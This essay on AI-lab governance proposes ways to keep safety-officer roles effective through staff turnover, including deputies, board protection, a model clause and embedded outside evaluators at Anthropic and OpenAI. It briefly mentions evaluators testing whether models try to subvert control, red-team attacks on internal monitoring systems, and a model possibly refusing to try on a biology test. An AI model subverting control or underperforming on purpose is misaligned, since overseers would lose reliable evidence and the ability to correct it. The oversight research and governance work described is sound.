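Jaeger (2015) describes a case where leadership mattered in the opposite direction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended an investment firm's former president for a year for consistently ignoring the compliance officer's requests for resources, which had led to compliance failures. The firm had both a post and an officer willing to speak up, and neither was enough. (The suspension presumably gave other presidents a reason to want something different.)

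Almost anything a company does can be attributed to what its leaders wanted, so this explanation risks explaining too much. Officers also influence what leaders want, and may have persuaded Anthropic's chief executive to pause. No AI developer has publicly described an officer stopping a launch that its leaders wanted, let alone a successor doing the same.

The answer may also depend on the decision. Even a new officer with little standing can probably get a doubtful biology test repeated if the chief executive is undecided and the delay is only a week. If the chief executive is determined to launch, the officer's formal powers and job security matter much more.

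## Designing oversight roles that survive turnover

Written rules can make it harder to leave a safety post empty or quietly fill it with someone compliant, and they can help preserve some of what the last officer knew. They cannot make a determined chief executive cautious. Each measure below addresses a particular way safeguards fail when people leave. All of them have drawbacks, and a company that wanted to could get around most of them.

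### Making launches wait for a qualified decision

Naming a deputy in advance settles who decides when the safety officer is gone. The deputy should see the same evidence as the officer and sign off some routine launches, perhaps one in four, because colleagues may not take a refusal seriously from someone who has never decided anything. The company has to pay a second senior person, and qualified people are scarce. It could evade the requirement by naming a busy executive who never attends a review. If the deputy has signed off no launches for a year, the appointment is probably nominal.

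If the officer and the deputy are both gone, the default should be that nobody can approve a launch. This delays safe models too, including new versions that fix a danger in an old one. A company could avoid the delay by calling a new model a minor update, or by releasing it widely as a "preview". Such labels can affect which safety measures a company takes. For example, OpenAI published no safety report with GPT-4.1 because it said the model was not a frontier model. The team that wants the launch therefore should not choose the label.

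A time limit on acting officers stops a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent. The limit should run from the day the post became empty, so that replacing one acting officer with another doesn't extend it. The main risk is that the board may hire in a hurry and be left with a poor choice for years. To evade the limit, a company could appoint a permanent officer for a week and then begin a new acting period, or drop the word "acting" and let the same person carry on, as American agencies have done. A cap on total acting time in any twelve months would stop a one-week appointment from resetting the limit. The change of title is harder to prevent unless the rule reserves approvals for an officer the board has properly appointed.

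### Protecting officers and committee members

When only the board can remove an officer, a chief executive who dislikes a refusal has to persuade several people first. The board should record its reasons for any removal so that a later director or a court can compare them with the officer's earlier objections. The rule should also cover reassignment, since OpenAI vacated its preparedness post in 2024 by reassigning Aleksander Mądry. The drawback is that a chief executive may spend months working with an officer they no longer trust. The chief executive could respond by taking away the officer's staff, so the board should also control the officer's budget.

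Reporting separately to a board committee frees the officer from research deadlines but puts some distance between the officer and the daily work. If the company moved the officer but left all the testers under the head of research, the officer would be independent but would see only what the research staff chose to send. Direct access to raw test results and the right to order a second run would help with both problems.

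Staggered terms slow the replacement of a committee's majority. If two of six seats come up each year, leadership needs two rounds of appointments to replace most of the members. The drawback is that weak members also stay longer. Leadership could most easily get around staggered terms by enlarging the committee, since seven new members could immediately outvote the original six. The rule therefore needs to fix the number of seats.

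### Passing on doubts and announcing changes

A handover file should record open concerns in enough detail for a newcomer to act on them. A useful entry might be: "The biology test scored low on May 3. The model may have been refusing to try. A run without refusals would settle this, but nobody has done one." Keeping the file takes time, and company lawyers may discourage frank entries that a court could later obtain. An officer under pressure can also write "no open concerns" every month. If the deputy and the board committee can add entries, the officer will find it harder to keep the file empty, and after an accident they can check whether anyone had recorded the problem.

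A public notice of changes lets outsiders ask questions while the answers still matter. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of major releases, the chance of a launch would be about 12% during a five-day delay and 42% during the three weeks it took for Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's departure to become known. The notice takes very little effort to write, but it may embarrass the company or expose the officer to unwanted attention. A company could avoid giving notice by describing someone who has effectively left as "on leave", so the duty to notify should begin when the officer stops making decisions, whatever their employment status.

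### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Researchers in AI governance have borrowed many proposals from corporate risk management. Jonas Schuett, in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), shows how AI companies could use a model common in banking. Research and product teams own the risks they create, risk and compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups for the board. Schuett argues that this would expose risks that nobody covers, make risk management more effective and help directors oversee management.

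The model helps identify duties that a departure has left uncovered. For example, after OpenAI's head of preparedness left in 2025, no one person there was responsible for keeping an overall view of the evidence. Under the model, a chief science officer who approves risk assessments both owns risks and challenges other risk owners.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues for internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. He thinks they could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. For a safety post, they could check whether the deputy attends reviews and whether launches actually wait after a refusal.

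Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. So a good head of internal audit may be another key person whose departure the company would need to plan for.

Auditors and safety officers both need somewhere to report. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices. One was a board risk committee, a permanent group of directors that oversees how the company manages risk. On average, the 51 respondents agreed with every practice on the list. This is good evidence that experts find the idea uncontroversial, but the survey could not show whether such committees restrain anyone. Anthropic's board and the OpenAI Foundation's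 board already have committees of roughly this kind, so it matters more whether a safety officer can reach them without going through management.

### A model clause

A developer could put most of these measures into its safety framework in about 120 words:

> The board appoints a Safety Officer and a deputy, who report to its safety committee and have no research, product or sales duties. The company may not release a model, or use it widely inside the company, without the Officer's written approval. If the post is empty, or the Officer is absent or has a conflict of interest, the deputy decides for up to 60 days. After that, or if the deputy is unavailable, the company must postpone launches, but staff may still stop a model. Only the board may dismiss, suspend or reassign either person, after hearing them and recording its reasons. The Officer keeps a file of open concerns, which the deputy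 and committee can read. The company publishes every vacancy, appointment and change of duties within five days.

The clause leaves out staggered terms because it creates a single officer and not a committee.

Suppose the officer resigns suddenly on June 1, two days before a launch. The deputy takes over that day and can hold the launch if the file raises a serious doubt. If the board has not appointed a new officer by July 31, the company must pause all launches until it does. But the public notice isn't due until June 6, so if the deputy approves the model on schedule, outsiders may learn of the resignation three days after the launch. The company could fix this by announcing a vacancy within five days or before the next launch, whichever comes first.

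A dismissal after an objection is a harder test of the role's design. Suppose the officer refuses to approve a model and the chief executive wants a new officer by the next day. The chief executive cannot suspend or reassign the officer alone, so the refusal stands until the board has met and heard the officer's side. If the directors then dismiss the officer, the decision passes to a deputy who has the same protection but, having just seen the officer dismissed after refusing, may well approve the model.

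The clause also gives directors no way to overrule a single refusal, so a board that trusts its officer but disagrees about a particular model can launch it only by removing the officer. A better version would add, "The board may overrule a refusal in writing, with reasons, and the chief executive may not vote." Directors would probably overrule officers more often than they would dismiss them, which would weaken the veto. But the officer would still be in the post for the next model, and the objection would be on record if it turned out to be right.

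Suppose the company offers the officer a promotion to head of research. The board has to approve the move, so the chief executive can't quietly remove a critic by promoting them. Once the officer starts the new job, the ban on research duties ends their safety role, the deputy takes over and the company announces both changes. At Anthropic, the same ban would require Jared Kaplan to give up one of his posts if he still holds both. Someone else would then sign, though he could still advise on what new models might do.

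Promoting a safety officer to run research has two weaknesses. An officer who hopes for the job has a reason to be lenient for months beforehand, and the deputy who takes over will be reviewing a former boss's models. A one-year wait between the two jobs would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it would also make the safety post less attractive to ambitious researchers.

### Emergencies and poor officers

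Rigid rules could block urgent action. The clause avoids the most dangerous case by letting staff stop a model at any time, but a launch that would itself reduce risk is harder to handle. If criminals find a way to misuse a released model while the officer and deputy are both unreachable, the company may need to replace it with a safer version that night. A developer could let the chair of the board's safety committee approve a replacement for seven days, provided it is no more capable than the model it replaces. A competitor's launch should not count as an emergency. The company would have to report each approval to the full board, because executives might otherwise treat ordinary deadlines as emergencies.

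The other worry is that formal protection could entrench a poor officer. This is a good argument against making anyone impossible to remove, but the clause only moves the decision to the board, which can dismiss an officer for incompetence. The power to overrule a refusal also limits the damage an obstinate officer can do in the meantime. A fixed term of about three years would let the board appoint someone else when the term ends, without having to prove a failure.

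Job protection is more likely to entrench a lenient officer than a stubborn one. Executives will complain about an officer who delays launches, while nobody at the company has an obvious reason to complain about one who approves everything. Internal auditors could reduce this imbalance by re-examining a few approvals each year and telling the board's committee which ones they would have questioned.

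### Anthropic's yearly review of procedure

A company could adopt a clause like this and then ignore it. A check like the yearly outside review of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could detect some violations, though Anthropic deliberately limits that review to what it calls "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

This narrow scope would suit the model clause, which consists mostly of dates and documents. A reviewer could establish when a post became vacant, who signed during the gap and whether the board recorded its reasons for a dismissal. Reviewers now have less to check because the RSP's governance section lacks such rules.

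Anthropic sets stricter conditions for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports than for those who review its procedures. It requires Risk Report reviewers to be free of financial conflicts, asks them to publish their findings and lets them criticise its conduct during the review. The governance section contains no similar terms for the procedural review and no promise to publish the result. The procedural review is also annual, so if an officer left just after one, the next would come almost a year later, when the company might have launched several models.

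### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outsiders who work at the company all year could notice a vacancy much sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators who would verify that the company kept its safety commitments. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive this access. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

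Evaluators inside a company can see things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls and norms around a model as on the model itself. These norms include whether anyone listens to the safety officer.

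Outside evaluators can also provide continuity. According to METR's list of updates, it published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and had published several more by November 2026. If Anthropic appointed a new Responsible Scaling Officer, METR's staff might remember more about the weak points in earlier reports than the new officer did.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. Sam Altman had also promised employee-like access in September, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table lists each organisation's task and what it may publish.

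| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Its risk assessments. Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only. OpenAI can request redactions |
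| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

None of the four OpenAI assignments seems to include checking who holds the company's safety posts. The assessors might still hear about a vacancy, but they could have trouble reporting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

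Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If engineers stopped consulting a safety officer, the officer's loss of informal influence would probably show up in messages long before it appeared in any formal record. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

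Redactions can seriously limit an outside review even where the company has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows.

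Delays also limit outside assessment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but would be less so for an empty safety post, because the company could launch a model during the delay.

### Who can end the access

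Neither company appears to have published a rule that stops it from ending an evaluator's access. Before the METR team arrived, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems right, and it makes METR different from the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Dismissing METR would hurt Anthropic's reputation, especially as METR could publicly explain what had happened.

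OpenAI could end its assessors' work without dismissing them by not renewing their pilots, which last four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, though its stated grounds for rejecting someone are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

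Evaluators who need a company's cooperation may also hold back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected decisions such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stood by its conclusions, and its candour is to its credit. A safety officer who hopes to keep the job faces much the same pressure to hold back.

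Embedded evaluation creates a new dependence on a small number of people. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026, and one METR employee and one from Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI that autumn. Because METR now has important assignments at both companies, losing a few experienced staff could weaken outside scrutiny of two leading developers at once. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until there are, a replacement evaluator cannot expect to reach the same answer by repeating the last one's procedure.

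Some of the remedies for safety officers would also work for evaluators. A developer could promise an evaluation organisation two years of access, let it replace its own staff, and require the board's approval to end the arrangement early. The evaluators could keep a file of open concerns for their successors. Transluce's terms already include something similar, because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee, which can halt a release, will still have those findings after the six weeks are over and the assessors have left.
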